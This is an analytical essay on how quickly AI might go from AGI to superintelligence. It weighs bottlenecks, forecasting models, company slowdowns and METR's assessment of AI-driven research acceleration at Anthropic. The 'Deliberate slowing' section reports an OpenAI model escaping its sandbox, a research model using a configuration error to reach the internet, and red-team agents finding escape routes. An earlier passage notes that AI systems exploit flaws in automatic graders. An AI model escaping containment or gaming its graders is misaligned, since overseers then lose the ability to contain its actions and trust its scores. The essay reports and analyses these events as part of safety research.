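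The higher estimate also varies with the data and method, falling to 1.49 if the data start in 2020 and to 0.89 if the price of computing is calculated differently. The paper calls these results qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1, although too close to it to distinguish the two. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now describe the findings as inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves computing for experiments out of its model and acknowledges that it could be a bottleneck, so a favourable result doesn't show that there would be enough chips.

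The best reply to the bottleneck argument is that AI researchers might learn more from small experiments. If a company can trust results from runs a thousandth of the size, it can do a thousand of them with the computing power needed for one large run. But human researchers already extrapolate from small runs, so AI researchers would have to keep getting better at it to remove the bottleneck. There is little sign of a shortage so far. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found no limits on computing power or data holding back Anthropic's progress in 2026, according to the news site KSL. But people still did much of the research there, and the shortage would appear when the number of researchers suddenly multiplied.

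Even perfect complements wouldn't stop progress while the supply of chips kept growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total computing power of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Progress would then depend on how fast companies could build and pay for data centres, which may be roughly the situation they are already in. Paying for them could become the harder part, because if spending on hardware kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would be almost 100 times as high after five years. Companies would need a great deal of revenue from AI to support that. If they got it, they could buy more chips, which would make the next systems better, although Cunningham and colleagues expect large economic feedback loops of this kind to be slower than the software loop.

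### The length of training runs

A company can't use a successor for research until the successor has been trained. Suppose a new generation takes nine months of research and three months of training. If AI makes the research ten times as fast, the cycle falls from 12 months to 3.9. Even if the research took no time, the cycle would still take three months, so AI could make it at most four times as fast, however many AI researchers the company ran. If superintelligence were three generations beyond AGI, the human-level stage and any stages between it and superintelligence would together last at least nine months.

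These numbers are only an illustration, and companies can shorten the runs in some ways. They can spread a run over more chips, but Genewein and colleagues point out that the time spent moving data between chips, or between a chip and its memory, can become the main limit on speed, after which adding chips helps less and less. Companies can also improve an existing model without starting again. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes pretraining, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a large dataset, as the slowest and most expensive stage. But Genewein and colleagues observe that the later stages have begun to use as much computing power as pretraining, or more. If most of the gains come from those later stages, the loop could repeat several times between pretraining runs. The gains from each base model would probably shrink eventually,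 and the company would have to pretrain another.

The time experiments take could also hold back progress. Genewein and colleagues note that even digital researchers running at superhuman speed would have to wait for the results of larger and larger experiments. If an experiment takes two weeks to run, a system that thinks a thousand times faster than a person still has to wait two weeks for the result.

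As Ord showed, a minimum like this rules out a singularity but not very rapid growth. It also makes it harder for AI to advance several generations before anyone outside the company notices the first. However, the jumps between models could be bigger if the AI researchers use the wait to prepare more changes for the next run.

### Data and checkable answers

The amount of text used to train models has grown faster than people write new text, and Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade. AI-written text is the obvious substitute, but training each model on the previous one's unfiltered output can stall improvement or make the models worse, because mistakes accumulate. Developers can get better results by using extra computing power to find good answers and training the next model only on those.

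Training AI on data it generates works best where a program can tell which answers are good. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that AI can invent many mathematics problems, keep the ones whose answers check out and use them as training data. In programming, it can run the code. Few other jobs have such a check. Nobody can run a program to check whether a manager was right to postpone a product, and the answer may take years to emerge. AI could therefore keep improving at mathematics and programming after it had run out of good examples for many other skills.

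Like Byrnes, Forethought researcher Tom Davidson expects better learning methods to solve most of this problem. Much more efficient learning must be possible, because a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, while the driverless car company Waymo needed vastly more data. But the teenager has already spent sixteen years learning how objects and people move, so a human needs more data than those 20 hours provide. The comparison also doesn't show how long it would take to find a better method.

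Reed thinks that even AI research depends on experience that nobody has written down, such as how to run a huge computing cluster or coordinate dozens of research projects. He told Transformer that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, it would take months to gather enough data, and the first attempt to learn from it would fail. Delays like these could lengthen the takeoff by several years. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds training environments for AI developers, describes a similar limit today. His company needs experts in attacking AI systems to design some of its tasks, and only a limited number are available to hire.

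Reed's example is more convincing for chip manufacturing than for software. Most of the work of improving algorithms already happens on computers, inside companies that can record it and that employ the experts. So a shortage of data would probably slow progress most after AI had become very good at software research, when it tried to extend its abilities to everything else.

Cunningham and colleagues model this possibility by separating narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which affect the wider economy. Only the narrow capabilities have to improve for the self-improvement loop to speed up. The broad ones could lag if each further gain in algorithmic efficiency did less for them than the last. The result could be an AI that was superhuman at AI research but worse than an ordinary professional at other work, such as managing a hospital. It would not be a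 general superintelligence and might not even be an AGI. This division is a strong simplification, as the paper acknowledges, because gains in checkable tasks would reach much of mathematics and programming and might later spread further.

AI research itself may also advance unevenly. Suppose half the cost of training comes from a process that AI can improve and half from one that it can't. Even if AI makes the first half free, training still costs half as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates and then stalls until AI can also improve the other process. A spurt might also end because the process AI is improving has little room left to improve. For example, code that already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Early on, a growth spurt could look just like an intelligence explosion from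 the outside.

A related difficulty, which Genewein and colleagues call the evaluation problem, would become most serious above human level. Developers need to measure whether a new system is better than the old one, but people can't easily grade work that is beyond them. AI systems are also good at finding flaws in automatic graders, so a system under strong pressure to raise its score may learn to exploit the grader instead of improving. Developers could have AI write the tests. They could also give it open-ended goals such as making scientific discoveries, but discoveries are rare, so feedback would be sparse and slow. Formal proofs are an exception because a simple program can check a proof that no human could have found. The evaluation problem would therefore probably hold back judgement and planning more than mathematics.

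### The abstraction barrier

Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, has proposed a more fundamental limit. Current models learn mostly from concepts that people have already put into words and symbols. Lerchner argues that computation alone can't discover new basic concepts, because this requires an agent that experiences the physical world and connects it to symbols. If he is right, an AI system might combine existing ideas faster than any human and remember far more of them, but never come up with an idea as new as force or gravity once was.

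Genewein and colleagues illustrate this abstraction barrier by imagining a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but text containing only scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity without calculus or the concept of universal gravitation.

That is probably true, but it would be just as true of any single person from that time. Humanity needed more than two centuries, many scientists and much better instruments to get from Newton to Einstein. A fairer comparison would give many copies of the model telescopes and laboratories and let them build on each other's results. The thought experiment shows that reading alone may not be enough, but it doesn't show that AI could never form a new concept. Lerchner's claim that forming one requires an experiencing agent is a disputed philosophical position,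 and the thought experiment provides little support for it.

Recent results don't settle the question either. AI has found new algorithms and proved new theorems, but most of these solved problems that people could already state in existing terms. Better evidence would be an AI system that introduced a concept that human scientists then found useful for problems the system's developers hadn't chosen.

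If the barrier exists, it could hold individual systems at about the level of AGI. Genewein and colleagues think that large groups of such systems might still become a superintelligence through speed and numbers. Such a superintelligence would be able to work out all the consequences of existing theories but not replace any of them.

AI might overcome the abstraction barrier by learning directly from sensors and experiments, but its progress would then depend on the speed of the physical world. Genewein and colleagues call this the embodied bottleneck. A system could propose a thousand biological mechanisms in an hour, but the cells needed to test them would grow no faster. Organisms and long-range weather are also too complex to simulate precisely. Better simulations and more laboratories working in parallel would help, except where each experiment depends on the last. Software research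 would be slowed least, since most of its experiments are digital. Even without an abstraction barrier, AI might far surpass humans in mathematics and software years before it did so to the same degree in medicine or chip manufacturing.

### Deliberate slowing

In 2026 the leading companies began to slow down on purpose. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company's largest planned training run resumed on 28 August.

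On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay urging the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. The four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again later that month, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company had teams of AI agents attack its defences, and the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes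 frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company now bars internet access during training.

Anthropic's measures were still in force at the start of December. In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. It will also wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build its successors, and it has paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. Smaller research projects continue, but UA.News reports that they will make up for only some of the delay.

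A delay of a given length holds back more progress when AI research is faster. If AI made research ten times as fast, a six-week halt to all research would hold back more than a year of progress at the old pace. Pausing only the release of models does not slow research, and could keep the public from seeing more of the intermediate models.

The 14-day wait limits the speed of the self-improvement loop by setting a minimum time between generations. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days. If nothing else took any time and each generation doubled software efficiency, a 14-day wait would allow 26 doublings a year, or a factor of about 67 million. A 90-day wait would allow four, or a factor of 16. But training also takes time. In the earlier example, where a cycle took 3.9 months, a 14-day wait would lengthen it to at most about 4.4 months and a 90-day wait to almost seven. The actual delay would be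 smaller, since older models could continue the research during the wait. Anthropic's rule is therefore mainly a safeguard against a very fast loop, while the wait Amodei recommended would slow even a moderate one.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also proposed limits that could stop progress at a chosen level. The Chinese version of the UA.News article, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, gives the fullest account. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants American law to slow self-improvement and to forbid companies to train or deploy models above capability levels chosen by regulators without adequate safeguards. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose a flexible limit on how far a superintelligence may exceed humans, which would rise as safety methods improved. A company would have to show that it could handle the risks of one level before moving to the next.

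A limit like this needs a good measure of capability. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their results hard to compare. A more serious problem is that much recent progress has come from rewarding models for correct answers, which needn't make them better at predicting ordinary text. A model could therefore become much more capable without approaching the limit.

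It is also unclear whether the companies would keep to any limit for long. Genewein and colleagues expect economic and military competition to push against a slowdown, and development could move to countries with weaker rules. Rivals that agree to slow down might also be breaking competition law. The blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's strategy of setting a good example while leading the field encourages others to race towards superintelligence too. However, the events of 2026 show that companies will sometimes delay valuable work after an accident, and Anthropic says its own delay didn't follow any incident. A serious accident could also make governments willing to impose limits they would now reject. So far, the pauses have lasted weeks, and the proposals for stricter limits are not yet law.

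### Which brakes could hold AI at a recognisable stage

Only a few of these obstacles would stop AI at a level that people could recognise. An abstraction barrier might keep individual systems near the level of the best human thinkers, at least in inventing new concepts, but this depends on an unproven hypothesis. The evaluation problem might stop progress at about the point where people could no longer tell better work from worse, though it has several possible solutions. A legal limit could stop progress wherever legislators chose if they could measure that level and enforce the limit, but it would require cooperation that doesn't yet exist.

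Limited computing power, long training runs, waiting periods and short pauses would mostly slow the move from AGI to superintelligence. They apply at every level of capability, so they would not hold AI at human level in particular. The delay could still matter a lot if the intermediate stage would otherwise be brief, because a few extra months per generation might give outsiders enough time to test one system before the next arrives. A severe shortage of chips could nearly halt progress, but the level of capability at which that happened would depend on when the money or electricity ran out.

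Scarce data, answers that are hard to check and slow physical experiments would make progress uneven. They seem the most likely causes of a lasting intermediate stage, because AI could keep improving its own software while its other abilities lagged. But that stage might look nothing like human-level AGI. AI would be far better than people at designing algorithms and proving theorems while still learning much of the work people do for a living, only as fast as real-world data and experiments allowed.

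## How long the passage from AGI to superintelligence would take

Forecasters have put the passage from AGI to superintelligence at anything from a few months to several decades. Their models look very different, but they all come down to the same division:

duration = distance ÷ average speed-up

The distance is the number of years the remaining research would take at the ordinary pace, without help from AI. The speed-up is how many times faster AI makes that research. If superintelligence is ten years of ordinary progress beyond AGI and AI makes research ten times as fast, the passage takes one year. With a speed-up of 100, it takes about five weeks.

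The speed-up is relative to the pace of human researchers, so a large one doesn't guarantee a large gain. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which a fictional company builds superintelligence by the end of 2027, gives the example of a field where human researchers would reach physical limits after five to ten more years. AI that made research 100 times as fast would reach the same limits in 18 to 36 days, and progress would then level off.

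The average speed-up is also easy to get wrong when the pace changes along the way. Suppose AI covers the first five years of a ten-year distance at five times the ordinary pace and the other five at 50 times. The first half takes a year and the second about five weeks, so the average speed-up is only about nine. Using the midpoint of the two speeds, 27.5, would give a passage of a little over four months instead of about 13. Most of the time goes into the slow first half, so a forecast depends heavily on how much the earliest systems speed up research.

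### The milestones in AI 2027

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the scenario's technical supplement, starts from a superhuman coder in March 2027, the scenario's date for one. It estimates how long AI would then take to become superintelligent through better software alone, with no increase in the computing power used for training.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Speed-up of software research | Years of human research to the next milestone | Median time to the next milestone |
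|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding side of AI research, as well as the company's best coder | 5 | 4 | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The whole job of the best AI researcher | 25 | 19 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than any human | 250 | 95 | 0.16 years |
| Superintelligence | Every cognitive task, vastly better than any human | 2,000 | – | – |

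For each of the first three systems, the company must also be able to run 30 copies per human researcher on its staff, with each copy finishing tasks 30 times as fast as the best person.

"Vastly better" also has a definition. The company's best researcher is better than its median one by some ratio, and a superintelligent AI researcher must be better than the best human by the square of that ratio. If the best researcher is worth six median ones, for example, the AI must be worth 36 of the best. Superintelligence requires a similar lead in every field.

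None of the four milestones is AGI. A superhuman coder might be worse than an ordinary adult at planning a wedding, although Kokotajlo and Lifland expect general abilities to improve alongside research skills. The second milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, is already close to superintelligence in AI research. They estimate that the company's superhuman AI researchers would amount to 50,000 workers at 30 times the speed of the best humans, or 1.5 million researchers at human speed. If that workforce could divide the work perfectly, it would match a decade of work by 30,000 experts in about ten weeks. That would meet the DeepMind report's standard for superintelligence, but only in AI research.

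The median forecast for all three steps together is about 13 months, which puts superintelligence in April 2028. The medians for the individual steps add up to only nine months, but a few very slow outcomes lengthen the combined forecast. The story is a little faster, with superintelligence arriving in December 2027. *AI 2027* warns that the year's events could plausibly unfold up to about five times slower or faster.

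Humans working without AI would need 118 years, so AI would have to speed up progress by an average of more than 100 times. The last step accounts for four-fifths of those years but takes the least time with AI. If the speed-up stayed at the superhuman coder's fivefold rate, the whole passage would take about 24 years.

### How firm these numbers are

The 118 years result mostly from diminishing returns. As in the standard growth model, AI improves by a fixed ratio each time the total amount of research doubles. Under the estimate's assumptions, it takes ten years of research to automate the company's median researcher and five more to automate the best one, so the total grows by a factor of 1.5. The next step is twice as large, so the total has to grow by that factor twice more, from 15 years to almost 34, which takes 19 years.

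Small changes in these guesses have large effects. If the step from the median researcher to the best one took ten years instead of five, the total would double, and the next step would take 60 years instead of 19. The published 80 percent ranges are therefore wide, at 2.3 to 380 years of human research for the second step and 2.4 to a million years for the third. As a result, the 80 percent range for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100. Quoting only the one-year median leaves out a substantial chance that the intelligence explosion fizzles.

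Much of the timing depends on the first speed-up, which is a reasoned guess. A superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times as fast, but people would still have to choose experiments and wait for the results. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore list ways that faster coding would help. A company could give all its chips to its best team for a while, run smaller experiments, catch bugs before they waste a run and test more variables at once. Multiplying these gains gives a speed-up of 5.8, which they round down to 5.

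The forecasters use three methods to estimate how much a superhuman AI researcher would speed up progress. Multiplying separate gains gives a speed-up of 417, which they reject because it feels too high. The second method starts with researchers who work 30 times as fast on the same chips, which would make progress about seven times as fast. Adjusting for their larger number, higher quality and lack of variety raises the estimate to 26. The third adapts a survey of five current and former employees of leading AI companies and gives 24. The last two estimates are close, but both rely on a second small survey for the effect of replacing average researchers with excellent ones. Its eight respondents were current and former OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees, all friends of the forecasters.

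The company FutureSearch combined three outside forecasters' estimates for the step from superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher. They thought the step would require 11.5 years of human research, fewer than the 19 estimated by Kokotajlo and Lifland, but expected it to take about a year rather than 0.3 years. These medians imply an average speed-up of around 12 times, compared with more than 60 for Kokotajlo and Lifland. Three people are far too few to settle anything, but their disagreement with Kokotajlo and Lifland was mainly about speed.

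### The later revisions

In December 2025 the group behind the scenario replaced its model. The new one starts from an automated coder, which can replace a company's entire coding staff (AI Futures, 2025). This is an easier standard than the superhuman coder, so the passage to superintelligence includes more progress. The new model also allows for growth in the supply of computing power, which the old one did not. It adds a milestone, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, between the superintelligent AI researcher and superintelligence. This milestone is the closest in either model to AGI defined by expert performance, though the group has largely stopped using the term because people use it in so many ways.

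The new model's median passage is longer than the old model's, which was about a year from the superhuman coder. The new model gives a 38 percent chance of a passage at least that fast. The estimate changed mainly because past AI progress suggested that research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, would improve more slowly than the old model had assumed. The group looked at how quickly AI has moved through the human range on other measures, much as AI Impacts did for chess and Go.

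In the old model, each doubling of the speed-up took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, each would take 1.2 times as long if only research taste were improving. If the first doubling took two months, five doublings would take about five and a half months in the old model and 15 in the new one. The estimate is very uncertain, since successive doublings still get faster in 38 percent of the new simulations. More chips and better coding would also speed up progress, so the actual passage would be shorter than research taste alone implies.

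Eli Lifland, who works on both models, adjusts the new one's output by judgement. With his settings, the model gives a 26 percent chance of getting from an automated coder to superintelligence within a year and 43 percent within three years, which he raises to 30 and 60 percent. He raises the three-year figure more because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip production and the rest of the economy, which would need more than a few months to matter. He also thinks companies with plenty of AI labour would shift to research that needs fewer chips.

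Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, trusts the model's estimate of how long the passage will take less than its estimate of when it will begin. The group's 2026 updates mostly concern when it will begin. In AI Futures' *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. The next update shortened the group's timelines slightly further.

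In the December model, an earlier start also goes with a shorter passage, partly because AI that is good at speeding up research does so both before and after it masters coding. Kokotajlo isn't sure this is right, because if the automated coder arrives late, companies will have built up a vast supply of chips by then, and the passage could be extremely fast.

### Years of progress in a single year

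In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden guess that there is about a 60 percent chance that a software-driven explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one. They do not set a threshold for superintelligence.

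These figures can't be compared directly with the much larger 118 years of *AI 2027*, because the years are different units. Davidson and Houlden count years at the recent pace, when companies were continually adding chips and researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland count years in which a fixed number of people work with a fixed number of chips and good ideas keep getting harder to find. Under their assumption about diminishing returns, going from 60 to 120 years of research brings only as much improvement as going from 10 to 20, so a century of such research could bring far less progress than a century at the recent pace.

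Whether ten years of AI progress in one year would be enough to skip the human-level stage depends on how far superintelligence is beyond AGI. Someone who thinks the gap is five years of progress at the recent rate would expect superintelligence within months, while someone who thinks it is 40 years would still expect a long wait after an explosion of this size.

AI Futures objects that Davidson and Houlden convert every kind of improvement into a number of extra workers, when better research taste might matter more. Their calculation also excludes growth in the supply of chips, which would add to the progress made in the year.

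### The recursive criticality model

The widest range of durations comes from a single model. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, puts AI capability on a scale from 0, for the present, to 1, for the limit of the current approach to AI. The model has one main equation:

dx/dt = r × (1 − x)<sup>2</sup> × e<sup>Φ</sup>

x is capability, and r is the basic pace of research. (It is unrelated to the returns to research, for which other models use the same letter.) The middle term makes research harder as AI approaches the limit. Halfway there, the same effort brings a quarter of the progress. Φ is the help that researchers get from AI, which arrives after a delay of half a year.

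Without this help, reaching level x takes 24 × x/(1 − x) years. Burtsev places AGI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8, so AGI arrives after 24 years and superintelligence after 96, a gap of 72 years. He chose the figure of 24 so that AGI would arrive in 2050, roughly in line with recent expert surveys.

He then makes the feedback stronger and leaves everything else the same.

| Strength of feedback | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence | Average speed-up during the passage |
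|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 72 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 52.8 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 11.8 | 6 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 2.69 | 27 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 | 160 |

The last column is the distance of 72 years divided by the duration. The distance is the same in every row, so the length of the passage varies only with the speed-up. The strongest feedback brings AGI forward by a factor of about five but shortens the passage by a factor of 160. Two people could therefore expect AGI in the same decade and disagree enormously about how soon superintelligence would follow.

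To test whether the feedback loop amplifies itself, Burtsev multiplies the strength of the feedback by the share of AI's contributions that survive testing and reach a successor, then divides by the rate at which research gets harder. If the result is above 1, a small improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle, and if it is below 1, the effect fades. At a feedback strength of 15, the result is still about 3.7 when AI reaches AGI. At a strength of 3, it rises just above 1 for a while and has fallen to about 0.7 when AI reaches AGI, but the passage from AGI to superintelligence is still six times as fast as it would be without feedback.

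Burtsev stresses that the durations are not forecasts and that both thresholds are illustrative. The durations depend heavily on where the thresholds are set. With superintelligence at 0.7 instead of 0.8, the interval without feedback falls from 72 years to 32, and at 0.9 it rises to 192. Nobody has measured the strength of the feedback, so the model can't be used to determine which row of the table matches the real world. It is useful because it shows what researchers would need to measure, above all whether each improvement in AI does more than the last to produce the next one.

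The model also has a version with several developers. In one case, three laboratories share so many improvements that the group amplifies itself, although none of them would alone. The first of them gets from AGI to superintelligence in 2.8 years. Three secretive laboratories with shorter development cycles take 6.1 years. In a third case, rival blocs put more effort into research and reach AGI earliest of the three cases, but then need about four and a half years because improvements spread slowly between them. A race might therefore bring AGI sooner without making the passage to superintelligence the shortest.

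A shortage of chips could slow the passage, however strong the feedback. For illustration, Burtsev supposes that superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI, even after savings from better algorithms. Suppose also that developers were already using all the available computing power when they reached AGI, and that the supply grew 3.3-fold a year, the estimate in Cunningham and colleagues' source. A hundredfold increase would then take almost four years, which would rule out the passage of 0.45 years.

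### What surveys and expert reports add

Most surveys cover when human-level AI will arrive, not what happens afterwards. Sarma and colleagues report that in AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The 69-year gap is not an estimate of the passage to superintelligence, because both questions concern machines replacing people rather than far surpassing them. The wording of a question can also shift the answer by ten to 15 years, which is longer than the whole passage takes in many of the models. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the estimated dates for both a weak and a strong form of AGI have moved much closer to the present, but they too cover only the start of the passage.

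In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, the median respondent gave a 10 percent chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of human-level machine intelligence, and a 60 percent chance within 30 years. Lifland gives a 60 percent chance that the passage takes at most three years. The two forecasts differ by more than 30 years versus three, because the survey's period starts when machines beat humans at every task, while Lifland's starts earlier, with an automated coder. However, many respondents had probably never modeled the question, and they answered before the release of ChatGPT.

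The DeepMind report gives no number of years for the passage. Genewein and colleagues think, with low confidence, that AI will most likely either level off before AGI or go fairly smoothly from AGI to a weak form of superintelligence. They consider a halt at exactly human level implausible because several of the obstacles they list would have to prove insurmountable. Their view assumes no intelligence explosion, but they don't rule one out, and it could make the passage quite rapid. They also think it possible that AI will pass AGI and reach superintelligence within the next decade or two, which includes the time it takes to reach AGI.

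Three years of progress in three months, a twelvefold speed-up, would count as an intelligence explosion under the definition in a September 2026 paper by Chan, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and others. The definition doesn't specify how many years of progress separate AGI from superintelligence, so an explosion in this sense could end far short of superintelligence.

### Where the estimates disagree

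| Source and date | Start | End | Length of the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | Machines outperform humans at every task | Vastly better than humans at all professions | 10% chance within 2 years, 60% within 30 |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task | Median about 1 year; 80% range from 3 months to over 70 years |
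| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | AI does all AI research | No fixed threshold | 60% chance of over 3 years' progress in under 1 year, 20% for over 10 years' |
| Lifland in AI Futures, December 2025 | Automated coder | Far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | 30% chance within 1 year, 60% within 3 |
| Burtsev, 2026 | 0.5 on an illustrative scale | 0.8 on the same scale | 72 years without feedback; 2.69 or 0.45 with strong feedback |
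| Genewein and colleagues, 2026 | Median human at most cognitive tasks | Better than large groups of experts at virtually all tasks | No figure; fairly smooth, or rapid if there is an explosion |
| Chan and colleagues, September 2026 | AI speeds up AI research | No fixed threshold | No figure; an explosion compresses years into months or less |

No two rows measure quite the same interval. The next table shows how much this matters by taking the median distances and speed-ups from *AI 2027* and changing one thing at a time. It assumes that the speed-up rises by a constant percentage for each year of progress covered. It ignores the uncertainty in the medians, so it is useful only for comparison.

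| Change | Length of the passage |
|---|---|
| None | 10 months |
| Definition: start at the superhuman AI researcher | 5 months |
| Definition: end at the superintelligent AI researcher | 8 months |
| Distance: the last step is ten times as long | 2.3 years |
| Speed-up: half as large at every milestone | 1.7 years |
| Speed-up: never exceeds 25 | 5 years |
| Speed-up: never exceeds 5 | 24 years |

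Changing the definition moves the result by a few months. If the last step required another 855 years of human research, it would take less than a year and a half longer, because AI would be working hundreds of times faster by then. The result depends most on how much AI speeds up research, especially on whether the speed-up keeps increasing after AI has taken over the work.

The definition of superintelligence matters much more if AI speeds up research only a little. In Burtsev's model without feedback, moving the threshold by a tenth of the scale changes the interval between AGI and superintelligence by 40 years in one direction and 120 in the other. If feedback is strong, the choice of threshold would hardly affect what governments had time to do.

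The forecasters disagree mostly about how fast research would go once AI was doing nearly all of it, so better definitions alone wouldn't resolve their disagreement. Nobody has seen research done that way, and Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he didn't expect much evidence about its speed in the following year. Measurements of how much AI speeds up research today can test the bottom of the range, around the speedup of 5 given for the superhuman coder, but not whether a speedup of 250 is realistic.

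### Named stages in the fastest models

Even in the fastest of these models, AI passes through named milestones. In *AI 2027*, the superhuman AI researcher lasts about four months before something better replaces it, and the superintelligent AI researcher lasts about two, so the public might see neither if releases are infrequent.

The forecasters chose the milestones before they ran the models, so we can't conclude from the results that real AI would pass through the same stages. Kokotajlo and Lifland allow for one exception, giving a 15 percent chance that the first superhuman coder will already be a superhuman AI researcher, or very close to one, because it is hard to guess in advance which skills will be hard for machines. In that case, the first step, between these two milestones, would take no time. Burtsev's capability curve has to cross the threshold for AGI because it is smooth.

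AI could pass through the AGI stage without AGI helping to develop superintelligence, though. In the fastest version of Burtsev's model, AI goes from AGI to superintelligence in 0.45 years, but an improvement takes half a year to feed back into research. Superintelligence therefore arrives before the first AGI has affected the pace of progress, and all the AI help along the way comes from systems weaker than AGI.

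## How strong the self-improvement loop is now

Forecasts of how AGI will lead to superintelligence depend heavily on how much AI speeds up AI research, and until late 2026 they relied mostly on guesses. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) replaced some of those guesses with data from inside a leading company. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably the main reason for the speedup.

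### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it from speeding up further. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, figures on training compute and headcount, records of how much code its staff had merged, and internal surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic declined a few of METR's data requests.

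The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that, according to METR, Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025.

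That interval covers only the statistical uncertainty in one index. METR also judges more broadly how fast Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks. Its best guess is again about twice the earlier rate, but it would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. Most of the project's staff hold this view, though METR acknowledges disagreements among them.

METR would have found a large speed-up surprising. Improvements get harder to find and much of AI progress comes from using more computing power, so progress should accelerate only if some other input grows remarkably fast. METR is confident that training compute doesn't explain the change. Anthropic may have used more of it every year, but that growth had not sped up enough to account for the result.

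METR attributes most of the acceleration in October 2026 to AI, but thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. If AI's share is roughly 80 percent, it accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase over the old rate, and Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI.

People were still in charge of the research, and staff told METR that AI mostly assisted them and could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself. But ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that they also described "signs of life", which suggests that such contributions could come soon. So AI seems to have nearly doubled the pace of research well before it could do the research alone. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking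 this possibility.

METR also saw no evidence that a lack of new algorithms, data, or compute for training or experiments would significantly limit progress over the next 12 months. This is weaker than evidence that no such limit exists. METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it learned more, and says it may have missed some.

### What the redactions and the index leave uncertain

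METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose the removals and whether the conclusions depended on the missing material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this included the analysis of bottlenecks.

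Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to speed up too. His concern is reasonable, because publishing the methods could worsen the problem METR was investigating. But the public now has to trust METR's judgement on how much of the speed-up came from AI, which is the part of the assessment that matters most for self-improvement.

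Zvi thinks METR had a stronger case than the one it was allowed to publish. That may be true, but METR says that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that neither its researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it.

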